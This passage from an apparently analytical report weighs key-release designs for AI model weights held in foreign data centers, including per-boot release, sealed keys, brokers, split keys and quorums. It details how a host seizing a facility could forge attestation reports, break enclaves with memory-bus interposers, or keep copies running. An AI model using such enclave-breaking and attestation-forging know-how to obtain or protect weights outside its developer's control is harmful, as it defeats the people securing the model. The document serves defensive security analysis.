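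A full power loss stops the model for good only if every copy of k was in memory. With a memory-only broker, the loss must also include the broker's own battery. A server with eight H100 GPUs can draw around ten kilowatts, so a facility with 2,048 such servers needs about 20 megawatts to keep its loaded copies running when the grid fails. A broker is an ordinary server that needs only a few hundred watts. A host that knows which machine is the broker can keep it running on a small generator, let everything else lose power, and boot the model again when the grid returns. A memory-only broker therefore protects the developer much less than the table suggests, unless the power fails before the host understands the system.

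A running broker is also easier to move than running GPU servers. Nobody is likely to drive hundreds of servers across a country without switching them off, but one broker on a battery would fit in a van. The host could also connect the two sites and start a second broker at the new site before closing the old site, if the release policy accepts the new machine.

A regional key service is usually in a different building, so a power failure at the facility may not affect it. A hardware security module in the facility may require operators' smart cards when it restarts, but the host can probably take those from whoever has them.

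### How fast the loaded copies disappear

Under per-boot release, the host loses a server's copy each time that server reboots. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives a well-known public figure for how often this might happen. During 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, that is 2,048 servers. If every interruption counts as a reboot of one server, the average time between reboots of any one server is

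T = 2,048 × 54 / 419 ≈ 264 days

If reboots strike servers independently and at a constant rate, the probability that a server has not rebooted after t days is

S(t) = e^(−t/T)

A copy spread over m servers needs all of them, so it survives with probability S(t)^m. With n brokers, one survivor is enough, so the probability that the key is still available is 1 − (1 − S(t))^n. The results for eight-server copies and three brokers are:

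| | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that can still run the model under per-boot release | 89% | 71% | 51% | 25% |
| Copies spread over eight servers that still run | 40% | 7% | 0.4% | almost none |
| Probability that at least one of three memory-only brokers survives, with no replacements | 99.9% | 98% | 88% | 58% |

The cut does not shut the facility down immediately. A host that had the model loaded on every server still has nearly nine tenths of its capacity after one month and half after six months. If the model was on only 500 servers at the cut, the host starts with those 500 and loses them at the same rate.

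A host that needs only one working copy could wait much longer. By the same formula, the last of 2,048 servers would reboot after an average of about 2,165 days, or nearly six years. That figure is only a rough estimate, since hardware ages and buildings lose power, but ordinary failures alone won't remove the last copy soon enough to help the developer.

Copies that need several servers are lost much faster. The 2,048 servers could run 256 copies of a model that needs eight servers per copy, and the formula leaves about 103 of them after 30 days and one after 180. Newer hardware reduces this problem for the host. A terabyte of weights fits in the memory of eight Blackwell GPUs, and one enclave can cover all eight, so one server can run the whole model and the first row of the table applies.

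The second row also holds only if a broken copy is useless, which depends on the developer's program. Each server in an eight-server copy has a different eighth of the weights, and when one reboots, the other seven still have theirs. If the program lets servers join new groups, the host can assemble complete sets from several broken copies. After 180 days, about 129 of the 256 servers that started with any given eighth would still have it, though the scarcest eighth would limit the host to roughly 118 complete copies. If servers couldn't regroup, only about one copy would be left. A developer can prevent regrouping by making the servers in each copy accept only the partners they started with.

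The brokers' 88% applies only if the host can't replace a broker that fails. If it can replace one in a day, it loses the key only when the other two brokers both fail within a day of the first. The probability of that is about 1 in 70,000 each time a broker fails. One of the three brokers fails every 88 days on average, so the host would keep the key for an average of about 17,000 years. Independent failures are then a negligible risk compared with an event that stops all the brokers together, such as a power loss or a software bug. If such an event happened once every two years on average, the key would still be available after 180 days with probability e^(−180/730), or 78%.

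With keys sealed on each machine, a server can still decrypt after a reboot and loses that ability only if its processor fails. Meta's list of causes includes two CPU failures in the 54 days, or about one per server every 150 years. At that rate, about 99.7% of the sealed keys would remain usable after 180 days. Two failures are too few for a reliable rate, but GPUs caused far more of Meta's interruptions than CPUs did, so the host would probably run out of working GPUs long before it ran out of usable keys.

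### What could make these numbers wrong

Meta's count includes events that wouldn't make a server lose its key. A faulty network cable can stop a training run without rebooting anything, and a program that crashes may restart inside an enclave that still has the key or the weights in memory. Training also keeps GPUs close to full load for weeks. A host that ran the model at a lower load and skipped every update that needs a restart could lose copies more slowly than the table shows, while a host without spare parts, trained technicians or reliable cooling would lose them faster.

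Some servers are less reliable than others, but the formula treats them all the same. If a tenth of the servers caused half of the interruptions, those would drop out early and the rest would fail at a little over half the average rate. After 180 days, 62% of all servers would survive instead of 51%. Failures that happen together have a less predictable effect. One cooling fault could stop a whole row of servers, so the host might lose nothing for two months and then a fifth of its capacity in an afternoon.

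The figure is also two years old and comes from H100s. Operators of newer GPUs seem to have published little data as complete, so it is safer to try a range. If servers reboot twice as often as Meta's count implies, 80% of them are still decrypting after 30 days and 26% after 180. If they reboot half as often, the figures are 94% and 71%.

### What physical attacks have obtained

All of these numbers hold only if nobody can break the enclaves. Since late 2024, researchers with physical access to servers have broken enclaves several times, using equipment a hobbyist could afford.

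SecurityWeek reports that BadRAM broke the protection of AMD's enclaves with $10 of equipment, and that the same researchers built Battering RAM in 2025, which cost $50 and worked against Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind much of the work, says the researchers extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. According to the equipment maker Keysight (2025), Battering RAM let them read and write SGX memory in plaintext and falsify the attestation of AMD virtual machines. WireTap, a separate attack from the same year, cost about $1,000 and produced SGX reports that looked genuine.

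Both 2025 attacks used servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attacked DDR5, which current GPU servers use, with a setup that cost under $1,000, where earlier work had estimated around $170,000. The researchers extracted the key that certifies attestation reports from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel's checks found nothing wrong with it. With that key they could sign SGX and TDX reports for programs running outside an enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language model's front end without protection, by presenting one computer's GPU report as another's. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the host.

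Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected platforms, and repeats that Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a response to members of the Battering RAM team, took the same position. AMD had introduced some defenses after BadRAM, but Battering RAM got past the check a server runs at startup.

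In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a newer physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor of EPYC chips from the 7003 to the 9005 series. AMD called this attack out of scope too but fixed it anyway, and most of the server updates had been available since late 2025. The bulletin gives no cost and few details, so it is hard to judge how practical the attack is.

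A software update is unlikely to help against the memory attacks. Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can learn from the repetitions. Intel's older SGX for desktop computers varied the encryption at every write but could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up the variation to protect up to a terabyte, and told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic at present. Even if a better processor appears next year, the host will still have its existing ones.

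The vendors leave physical security to the data center's guards, and after a seizure the host employs the guards.

Some attacks don't need physical access to the chips. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, derive their report-signing keys. An attacker with that secret can forge reports that show any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. *Fabricked*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes how a host that controls an AMD server's motherboard firmware can defeat the enclave during startup. Tom's Hardware reports that such a host could read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its reports. Whoever seizes a facility becomes the host and controls the firmware on every motherboard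 in it.

### Which designs let the host use them

The memory attacks in this list that use special equipment require it to sit between the processor and its memory, and fitting it in an ordinary server means switching the machine off. *Fabricked* takes effect during startup, so it also requires a restart. The need for a restart matters more than the price of the equipment, because only some designs let the host restart a machine without losing the key.

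Under strict per-boot release, switching off a server erases what the host wanted to steal. The host can then fit any equipment, but the enclave that starts on the altered server can't get k, so the attack works only on a server that the host prepared earlier. An operator planning to turn against its customer could fit the equipment during routine maintenance, let the server boot while the key service still releases k, and attack it after the cut. The developer might find the equipment by inspecting the servers, but attestation wouldn't reveal it. If the developer permits live migration, the host could also prepare a server after the cut and move a running copy onto it, which is another reason to forbid migration.

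A machine with a sealed key has no such protection. The host can switch it off, take it to a laboratory, fit the equipment and start it, and the processor will unseal k as before. If the attempt fails, the host can try again with a different method. It can also wait, because a sealed file made in 2026 will still open in 2031 if the processor works. Researchers published all of the attacks described here within two years, so by 2031 the host may be able to buy a tool for an attack that it couldn't have carried out on its own.

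The host can also try to recover the sealing key without reading the enclave's memory. Shen and Qin aimed to forge attestation reports, but AMD's firmware lets a guest derive its sealing key from the same chip-specific key that signs those reports. So someone with the root secret of a Milan processor could probably compute the sealing key for any program on that chip and open the sealed file on an ordinary computer. This would also defeat the rule that older firmware can't derive the keys of newer firmware.

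The answer is less certain for Intel's processors. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) explains that every chip has its own root sealing key, but that Intel encrypts these keys with a wrapping key shared by all processors of the same microarchitecture. In March 2026, researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted the wrapping key from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. The security blog Unmitigated Risk notes that nobody has demonstrated this extraction on a current server processor, and that no update could fix the problem because the keys are in the hardware. If someone extracted the wrapping key from a server chip, the host would still have to read each chip's own encrypted secret, but it could remove the chip and work on it for years.

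An easier way for the host to get k from a local broker is to take the attestation key from any server in the building and forge a report for a program that prints k. The broker will release k to that program, so the host never has to attack the broker's own machine. Forged reports don't open a sealed file, because the processor derives the sealing key from the program that is actually running.

Protecting the broker's stored key better doesn't help here, because a hardware security module that releases k to anyone with valid evidence will also accept forged evidence. A regional key service that accepts Intel or AMD reports has the same problem. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's own hardware and signing keys, so the published attacks on Intel and AMD don't transfer directly, but a host that controlled the provider's local operation might find another attack.

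One proposed defense against forged reports assumes that the attacker is outside the facility. Chuang and colleagues suggest keeping a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. In Sakurai's version, the organization that owns the machines signs each processor's identifier. An attacker who extracts a key from a machine at home then fails the check, because the key is tied to an identifier that the organization hasn't signed. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with access to the organization's own machines, but a host that has seized the facility has access to all of them. The processors on the broker's list are the same ones the host is taking apart. The organization can revoke a processor's certificate, but after the cut the developer can't notify a local broker.

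Such a list is much more useful to a developer whose key service is abroad. Once the service stops answering the seized facility, the host can't deceive it from there. But the service probably has to keep answering the developer's other facilities, and the host could carry a stolen attestation key out of the building and send a request from somewhere else. A forged report signed with that key would still be tied to a seized processor, so the service will refuse the request if the developer has removed every processor in the seized facility from the list.

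This works only after the developer knows about the seizure. An operator still pretending to be loyal can extract an attestation key, use it to forge a report from a listed processor, and receive k from abroad as usual. Per-boot release protects the weights from that operator no better than a local broker does, though it gives the developer a record of the request.

### Machines that are still running

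All three basic designs leave the weights on running machines exposed. The host can use software attacks that need no restart, though it can't fit new equipment to a running server's memory. One such attack, StackWarp, published in January 2026, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. According to Shen and Qin, it can corrupt data inside a confidential virtual machine or redirect a program running there. AMD has released updates, but the host has a strong incentive not to install them.

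Other attacks on running machines are less dangerous to the developer than they sound. TDXRay, from 2026, reconstructs users' prompts word for word from a language model running in an Intel enclave by tracking which parts of memory the program accesses. That is a serious problem for a company's customers, but after a seizure the host is probably writing the prompts itself, and the prompts don't give it the weights.

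The GPU is a more direct target because it doesn't encrypt its memory. NVIDIA's design doesn't defend against an attacker who opens the GPU's package and probes the connection to the memory inside, because such attacks are considered "highly impractical", according to Gu and colleagues. The attacker would have to work while the chip was running, since a reset wipes the memory before the GPU can be reused. A state with thousands of seized GPUs could destroy many of them while practicing, so "highly impractical" may be too optimistic, but nobody appears to have demonstrated the attack.

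Per-boot release limits how many running servers the host can work on, though it doesn't make any one of them safer. At Meta's rate, 2,048 loaded servers would give the host about 540,000 server-days of access before the last one rebooted, half of it within the first six months. With sealed keys or a local broker, the host can restart any server that goes down, so the total keeps growing for as long as the hardware lasts.

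### Why one weight key is enough

The host needs to extract k from only one machine, because every machine decrypts the same file C. It can then use k to decrypt the weights on any computer, and the developer can't take k back.

Having many machines therefore makes the key less safe. If an attempt on one server has a 1% chance of success, and attempts on different servers are independent, a host with 100 servers has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a host with 500 has a chance of over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a method that fails on one server will often fail on an identical one for the same reason. Having spare servers still helps the host, because it can damage some of them while learning what works.

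Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions with a market value of about $57 million. All of its validating machines kept the same master key in their SGX enclaves. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data.

The developer could encrypt the weights separately for each machine, giving each its own key. This would help if the machines stored different secrets, but it adds no protection for a model that fits on one machine. Every file decrypts to the same weights, so the host only has to extract the key from the weakest machine. Separate keys help somewhat when a copy spans eight servers and each server can decrypt only its own eighth, because the host then has to recover eight keys.

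A short key is also much easier to steal than the weights. A flaw that leaked one bit a minute would reveal the 256 bits of k in less than five hours, while a terabyte of weights would take about 15 million years at that rate. A program that erases k as soon as it has decrypted the file removes the easiest target from a running server. The key stays erased under per-boot release, but a sealed machine or a local broker brings it back at the next boot, and the host can choose when that happens.

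## What developers and host countries each want from the key

If the key comes from abroad, the developer rather than the host decides when a machine gets it back after each restart. A country whose banks or hospitals rely on the model may not want a foreign company to have this power over machines within its borders.

### The developer's case

Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments). Anyone who gets the weights pays only to run the model and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present enclaves as a way to install a model on a customer's premises without sharing it with the customer. NVIDIA's division of roles appears to follow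 the same principle, since the platform's operator gets neither the unencrypted weights nor the model keys.

These sources require only that the host can't read the key, which is a weaker requirement than letting the developer withhold it. RAND covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights but excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces. A host that seizes a facility and keeps booting the approved program hasn't copied the weights, so most of RAND's advice doesn't address it. The developer may still have strong reasons to stop that host, because people may hold the developer responsible for what the model does, and sanctions or export rules at home may forbid it to serve whoever has taken over.

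### What RAND's rule on keys requires

RAND defines five security levels, and the top two are for models that states might try to steal. At level 4, it asks developers to run the model in an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), when suitable hardware is available, and sets three conditions. The enclave must resist physical attack, though RAND noted that GPU enclaves did not. It may run only audited and signed code, which decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response. The key that encrypts the weights must be "generated within the TEE and stored only within the TEE".

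The passage describes one enclave that both decrypts the weights and runs inference, which supports Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reading that the key store has to be inside the enclave that runs the model. A key service in a second enclave abroad would store the key outside that enclave. Pattern Labs was also well placed to interpret the rule because its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, as Irregular points out.

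Their own summary of the rule is looser, though, because it leaves out "only" and later describes the requirement as "TEE-isolated" keys. An enclave in the developer's home country could isolate a key just as well as one in the facility, so a key service abroad could satisfy the summary but not RAND's exact wording.

Neither version specifies where the enclave has to be. RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights, and names no country. The surrounding rules assume the building is under friendly control. Third parties may never enter the protected area, and the developer or a high-end security company, rather than the building's owner, handles physical security. RAND doesn't discuss what should happen to the key if those guards lose control of the building.

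The rule also doesn't cover what happens at a restart, which matters most after a seizure. If an enclave generates its own key, encrypts the weights with it and keeps the key only in memory, a power failure erases the key and makes the file on disk unreadable. The developer then has to send the weights again over an encrypted channel, and the new enclave encrypts them under a new key. This follows RAND's wording closely and lets the developer refuse, as it can under per-boot release. But it is slow. Sending a terabyte at 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, so sending it to 2,048 servers in turn would take 19 days. An enclave that seals its key to the processor doesn't need the weights sent again and arguably complies with the rule too, but it can restart without the developer.

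RAND's rule specifies who may read the key and, if taken literally, which enclave holds it. The developer still decides whether that enclave can recover the key by itself. A developer that puts a self-restarting key store in a foreign building because of this rule is doing more than the text requires.

RAND's fifth level reduces the developer's control in one respect. For models in production, including those on customers' premises, RAND recommends a tamperproof device that stores both the weights and the key, and that can run and fine-tune the model but never output the weights. RAND knew of no such device. If one existed and its storage survived a power failure, a host that seized it could probably keep using the model for as long as the device worked.

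The same level permits loss of access, which is the main drawback of withholding a key. It forbids any backup method for recovering keys, so data whose key is lost stays lost. It also ranks security well above availability, so staff may not break a security rule even to get a failed system running again. A developer that refused to put a spare key in the building would be following that principle.

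### Later guidance for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists, is turning level 5 into a detailed standard. The March draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires each AI accelerator to keep the keys it uses to decrypt data and prove its identity in a secure element, a protected store that the host system can't access. Its rule on key storage doesn't specify which country the accelerator should be in, or whether the weight key should remain in the secure element after a restart.

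Under the draft's network rules, a developer could probably run its key service at a home site and release the key from there at every boot. The rules forbid connections to outside networks, but the protected network can span several sites, joined by links with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. (The draft's "Weight Enclave" is an isolated part of this network in a single building, so it is much larger than the enclaves described here.) Strict limits on outgoing data keep the weights from leaving, but a request for a 32-byte key is tiny.

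Such a link might be hard to rely on. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a long-distance connection can be made secure against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also leave open how to provide backups for encryption devices that fail closed. If one broke, the link would go down and new boots would stop. The draft lists availability as a goal alongside secrecy and integrity, so extending it to facilities that serve customers will require addressing this problem. For now, it mainly concerns a laboratory that uses AI to automate its own research.

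The guidance is still at an early stage. In July, NIST (2026) listed the draft on a workshop agenda along with a RAND standard for level 3 and a separate framework for AI data center security.

### Keeping the key store offline until someone needs it

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also propose "controlled availability" for particularly risky models. The developer keeps the key store disconnected by default and connects it, automatically or manually, only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights. They suggest this to reduce the risk that an attacker will make an unexpected request for the key, and they recommend logging every use.

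This works well for a key service abroad. The figures from Meta's training run imply about eight reboots a day among 2,048 servers. If the developer connected the key store briefly once a day, a server that rebooted would wait 12 hours on average, so about four servers would be idle at any time, or 0.2% of the total. With one connection a week, about 27 would be idle, or 1.3%. A mass restart after a power failure would cause much more idle time, unless the developer could open the connection early.

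In return, a host that seized the building between connections couldn't load the model onto extra machines before the developer noticed. A manual connection also gives someone a regular chance to ask who is running the facility. An automatic connection protects less because it opens for any request that looks normal.

The proposal is much weaker when the key store is in the facility, because the host can reconnect a disconnected server as easily as the developer's staff could. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that controlled availability could work with any of their three places for the key store, but it is hard to see how it would work for a store inside the inference enclave, which has no outside link to disconnect.

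### Would a local key have helped in the Gulf?

The host's most practical argument for a local key is that links and data centers fail. Early on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, the drones directly hit two of the three Emirati zones (a zone is a cluster of one or more data centers). The strikes caused structural damage and power failures, and water used to fight the fires did further damage.

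On April 30, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). A second Bahraini zone also failed in April, making the whole Bahrain region unavailable. In September, Amazon said it couldn't restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the Emirati zones, according to a Reuters story in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Markovic (2026) reported permanent losses of customer data in both countries in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

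A local key can't start a server that a strike has destroyed, and the strike may also destroy the local copy of the key. The developer of a model has its own copy at home, but other customers could be worse off if their key is kept only in the region, because without it they can't decrypt a backup stored in another country.

Some machines may have been intact but without electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that the power was cut because of the fire risk and that Amazon was waiting for permission to restore it. No key would have helped until the power came back. After that, if the link abroad was still down, a sealed key would have been useful, but a memory-only broker would not.

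The third Emirati zone kept running, although the damage elsewhere affected some of its services. The disruption included Amazon's storage and database services, which many other Amazon services depend on, so a key service in the same region might have failed too. A key service abroad would have needed only a working network path. None of these reports describes an Amazon site with power and working machines but no link abroad, which is when a local key helps most.

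Cable cuts come closer to that situation, but the recent ones in the Red Sea mostly slowed traffic. After several cables were damaged in early 2024, the Hong Kong operator HGC estimated that a quarter of the region's traffic was affected, and carriers rerouted it. When cables near Jeddah failed in September 2025, Microsoft warned its cloud customers of longer delays and rerouted traffic. A detour that added a fifth of a second to each message would lengthen the key exchange by a second or two, on a boot that has to load a terabyte, so a local key would have made almost no difference.

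A government can cause a more complete break by itself. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran cut most of its international internet traffic for several days and said it was defending against cyberattacks. A data center that had power but no link would, under per-boot release, lose only the servers that rebooted. At the rate implied by Meta's figures, that is about 23 of 2,048 servers in three days, or 11% in a month. A power failure during the same period would stop all of them, and until the link returned, the facility could resume work only if it had a local key.

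A backup link is a cheaper remedy for most of these failures, so a country that worries only about broken cables doesn't need to keep the key in the building. If one key exchange takes 50 kilobytes, which is probably an overestimate, 2,048 servers booting together need about 100 megabytes. A satellite connection of one megabit per second could carry that in 14 minutes. The government would have to permit the satellite terminal, and the chip makers' verification services would have to be reachable.

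### The fear of a foreign switch

A backup link does not help a country that fears the developer will refuse its key requests. The risk of refusal is the stronger argument for a local key, and recent events give governments reason to take it seriously.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services, including email, to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. India had not imposed those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people would approve of that decision, but it also showed other defense ministries that a foreign supplier could cut off services even to a close ally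 of the supplier's government.

The case of the International Criminal Court is less clear. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Microsoft said it had never stopped its services to the court.

AI models can become unavailable too. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted about 18 days. A ministry that had built a service on the model would have needed a replacement for that time, whatever the reason for the suspension.

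Withholding a key stops a model more slowly than closing an online service, which can cut off every customer at once. If a developer only refused new requests for the weight key, a foreign facility would lose about 7% of its servers in 18 days at Meta's rate, and the rest would keep running. This may reassure a host country that expects short disputes, but much less so if running copies have to renew their permission or the local power supply is unreliable.

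Some governments now address this concern in their rules. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) grades cloud services for public buyers, and its highest grade allows no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU. It would be hard for a service to earn that grade if an American company had to release the weight key at every boot. Vendors also sell air-gapped models to governments that won't accept such a link.

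Customers in Europe already use external key managers to deny an American cloud provider access to their data. A model developer wants the same power to deny the host country access to its weights. Each side can control the key to its own data, but they can't both control the weight key, because a local key that keeps working during a dispute with the developer also keeps working after a seizure.

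### What Gulf agreements disclose

No published Gulf agreement appears to specify where the weight keys are held. The public announcements deal mostly with chips, electricity and who will run the buildings. When the United States and the Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US government said American companies would operate its data centers. OpenAI said the Emirati company G42 would build the first large cluster there, Stargate UAE, and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. An American operator helps the developer during normal operation, but after a seizure the operator's staff may have left or be under guard.

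In May 2024, Reuters reported that a later phase of Microsoft's partnership with G42 could involve exporting model weights. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought promising ways of encrypting weights in use would take at least another year to develop. One alternative was to house the chips and weights in a physically separate part of the data center and restrict who could enter. That would keep out a curious employee of the host company, but it would not stop soldiers from entering.

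Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published for consultation in April 2025, would let a foreign government operate a data center in the kingdom under that government's laws. A developer's home country could then have legal authority over the building that holds the weights. The draft doesn't appear to address the weight keys, and a legal promise offers little protection after a seizure because the host has already decided to break it.

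The drone strikes may change some of these plans. Reuters reported in September that the Emirates were considering underground and blast-resistant construction for a major AI project and might spread it over several sites. Each new site would need a reliable link to a key service abroad or, if it used a local broker, would be another place from which a host could take the key.

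## Designs in between: split keys, quorums and limited boots

A developer and a host country that disagree about where to keep the weight key k could compromise by splitting it between the building and somewhere abroad, or by keeping all of it in the building but limiting how often it can start the model. A cut-off machine still can't detect whether the cause is an outage or a seizure, so if honest operators can boot ten servers without a link, a host can too. But most outages leave some links working, and ten boots are worth much less to a host than an unlimited number.

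### Two-part keys

For each machine, the developer picks a random 32-byte string k₁ and computes

k₂ = k ⊕ k₁

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining k₁ and k₂ in the same way gives k back, but either part alone is a random string that reveals nothing about k. The enclave receives k₁ at its first boot and seals it to the processor, while the key service abroad keeps k₂. At each later boot, the enclave unseals k₁, attests to the key service, receives k₂ and combines them.

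After the cut, the host can make the machine unseal k₁ as often as it likes, but k₂ doesn't arrive, so no new copies start. The host loses the copies already loaded at the same rate as under per-boot release.

Splitting the key helps if somebody breaks into the key service. The intruder gets only a list of k₂ values, each useless without the k₁ that only one processor can unseal, whereas under ordinary per-boot release the intruder would get k itself. The developer has to keep its own copy of k somewhere else, preferably offline. A state that had also seized the building could boot the machines with the stolen k₂ values, but it would still have to break an enclave to read k.

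The split also hinders an operator who pretends to be loyal while forging attestation reports. A forged report can get k₂ from the key service, but it can't open a sealed file, so the operator has to defeat the sealing too. On AMD's Milan processors this may take little extra work, because the chip secret that Shen and Qin extracted can probably be used both to forge reports and to unseal files.

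An ordinary outage is at least as disruptive as under per-boot release. A boot fails if the link is down. It also fails if an update has broken the seal, and the developer then has to send k₁ again.

Administrators can already set up a two-part key for an ordinary disk. Red Hat's *Configuring automated unlocking of encrypted volumes by using policy-based decryption* gives an example in which the disk-unlocking program Clevis needs both a Tang server and the machine's own TPM. According to the Clevis documentation, decryption works only if both succeed. Administrators can also use a Trustee broker as one part, which adds the attestation check that Tang lacks. Red Hat advises keeping a Tang server physically separate from the data it protects, partly so that its owner still controls it if the cloud is at risk.

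Two details of this software could undo the protection. The configuration includes a threshold for how many parts must succeed. If an administrator sets it to one instead of two, the TPM alone can unlock the disk, and the machine keeps booting after the cut. Clevis also leaves the disk's existing password valid, and Red Hat recommends a strong one in case the TPM's registers change. A host that finds this password can unlock the disk without either part.

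Nobody appears to have published a two-part design specifically for model weights, but a developer could build one from existing software.

### Quorums across countries

A developer can also divide k among several holders so that any t of them can rebuild it. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing. The developer treats k as a number and picks random coefficients for a polynomial whose value at zero is k:

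f(x) = k + c₁x + c₂x² + … + c₍t₋₁₎x^(t−1)

Holder number i receives f(i) as its share. Any t shares determine the polynomial, and therefore k, while t − 1 shares fit every possible k equally well. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which makes this exact. At each boot, the enclave attests to each holder separately and rebuilds k from the first t shares it receives.

Suppose there are n holders, of which h are in the host country. After a seizure, the host can take those h shares or force the holders to answer. To stop it from rebuilding k without help from abroad, the developer needs

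t > h

The developer also doesn't want the local holders to have a veto. If they stop answering, because of a political dispute or because a strike has destroyed their servers, the holders abroad should still be able to release k by themselves:

n − h ≥ t

Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 2h, so more than half of the holders must be abroad. With five holders and two of them in the host country, only a threshold of three works. The table shows when a machine can boot.

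| Foreign holders within reach | Both local holders answer | One local holder answers | No local holder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Boots | Boots | Boots |
| 2 | Boots | Boots | Fails |
| 1 | Boots | Fails | Fails |
| 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

While both local holders respond, the facility can lose any two of its three foreign links and still boot. If each link failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, a facility that relied on a single key service abroad would be unable to boot for about 88 hours a year. With the quorum, that falls to about 30 seconds. But real links often share cables, and a government that shuts off international traffic, as Iran did in June 2025, cuts all three at once. A facility with no foreign links can't boot, whether or not anybody has seized it. The quorum therefore still fails closed, but an honest facility is less likely to be unable to boot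 than it would be with a single foreign key service.

Three ordinary key services in three countries would also tolerate two broken links, but each would hold all of k, so an intruder would need to break into only one of them instead of obtaining three shares from the quorum. The quorum loses this advantage after a seizure, because the host already controls two shares and needs only one more.

For the same reason, all three foreign holders have to refuse the host. If one of them hasn't heard about the seizure, or its own government orders it to answer, the seized machines can boot again. The developer should therefore run the foreign holders itself or be able to stop them quickly. It could also raise the threshold, for example to four of six holders, two of them local. The host would then need two foreign holders to answer, but so would an honest facility during an outage. In either arrangement,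 the developer can withdraw k permanently by having every foreign holder delete its share, since the two local shares alone can't reconstruct k.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that releases a key in this way. An operator runs a language model and publishes each request and answer in encrypted form. If somebody disputes an answer, several verifiers each start an enclave. The holders of the key shares check each enclave's attestation report and send their shares over encrypted connections. Each enclave rebuilds the private key in memory, decrypts the record, reruns the model to compare the answers, and erases the key. This key protects users' prompts and the model's answers, not the weights. A developer could use the same exchange for a weight key, but would have to choose the holders' countries according to the two conditions.

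Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenAI, also sells EigenCompute, a service for running programs in enclaves. EigenCompute's key service doesn't yet work this way. According to EigenCloud's *EigenCompute KMS*, the company runs a single key server on Google's cloud and planned to release a distributed version in the first quarter of 2026, but EigenCloud's *Security and Trust Model* still listed a single operator in July. The planned version would require two thirds of the key holders to cooperate. With nine holders, three of them in the host country, that means six shares, which meets both conditions. The host would need shares from three foreign holders, and an honest facility would need working links to three foreign holders.

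OutLayer, which manages wallet keys for blockchain users, combines a quorum with a broker. Its broker runs in an enclave and derives users' keys from a master key that it never saves to disk. According to OutLayer's *MPC Vaults*, the broker requests the master key at every start from a network of holders, none of which assembles it alone. A local broker for model weights could likewise request its master key from holders abroad. It would keep releasing k after the cut until it restarted, so it would cover more outages than a quorum that every server has to contact, but it would also give a host more access to k after the cut.

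No published system appears to split a weight key across countries.

### A fixed number of boots

A boot allowance leaves all of k with a local broker, which may release it only a set number of times without hearing from the developer. While the link is up, the developer regularly signs a new, higher limit. During an outage, the broker checks each attestation report as usual, raises a secure counter by one and then sends k. Once the counter reaches the limit, the broker stops sending k. The broker must raise the counter before it sends k, because otherwise the host could cut the broker's power between the two steps and get a boot without it being counted.

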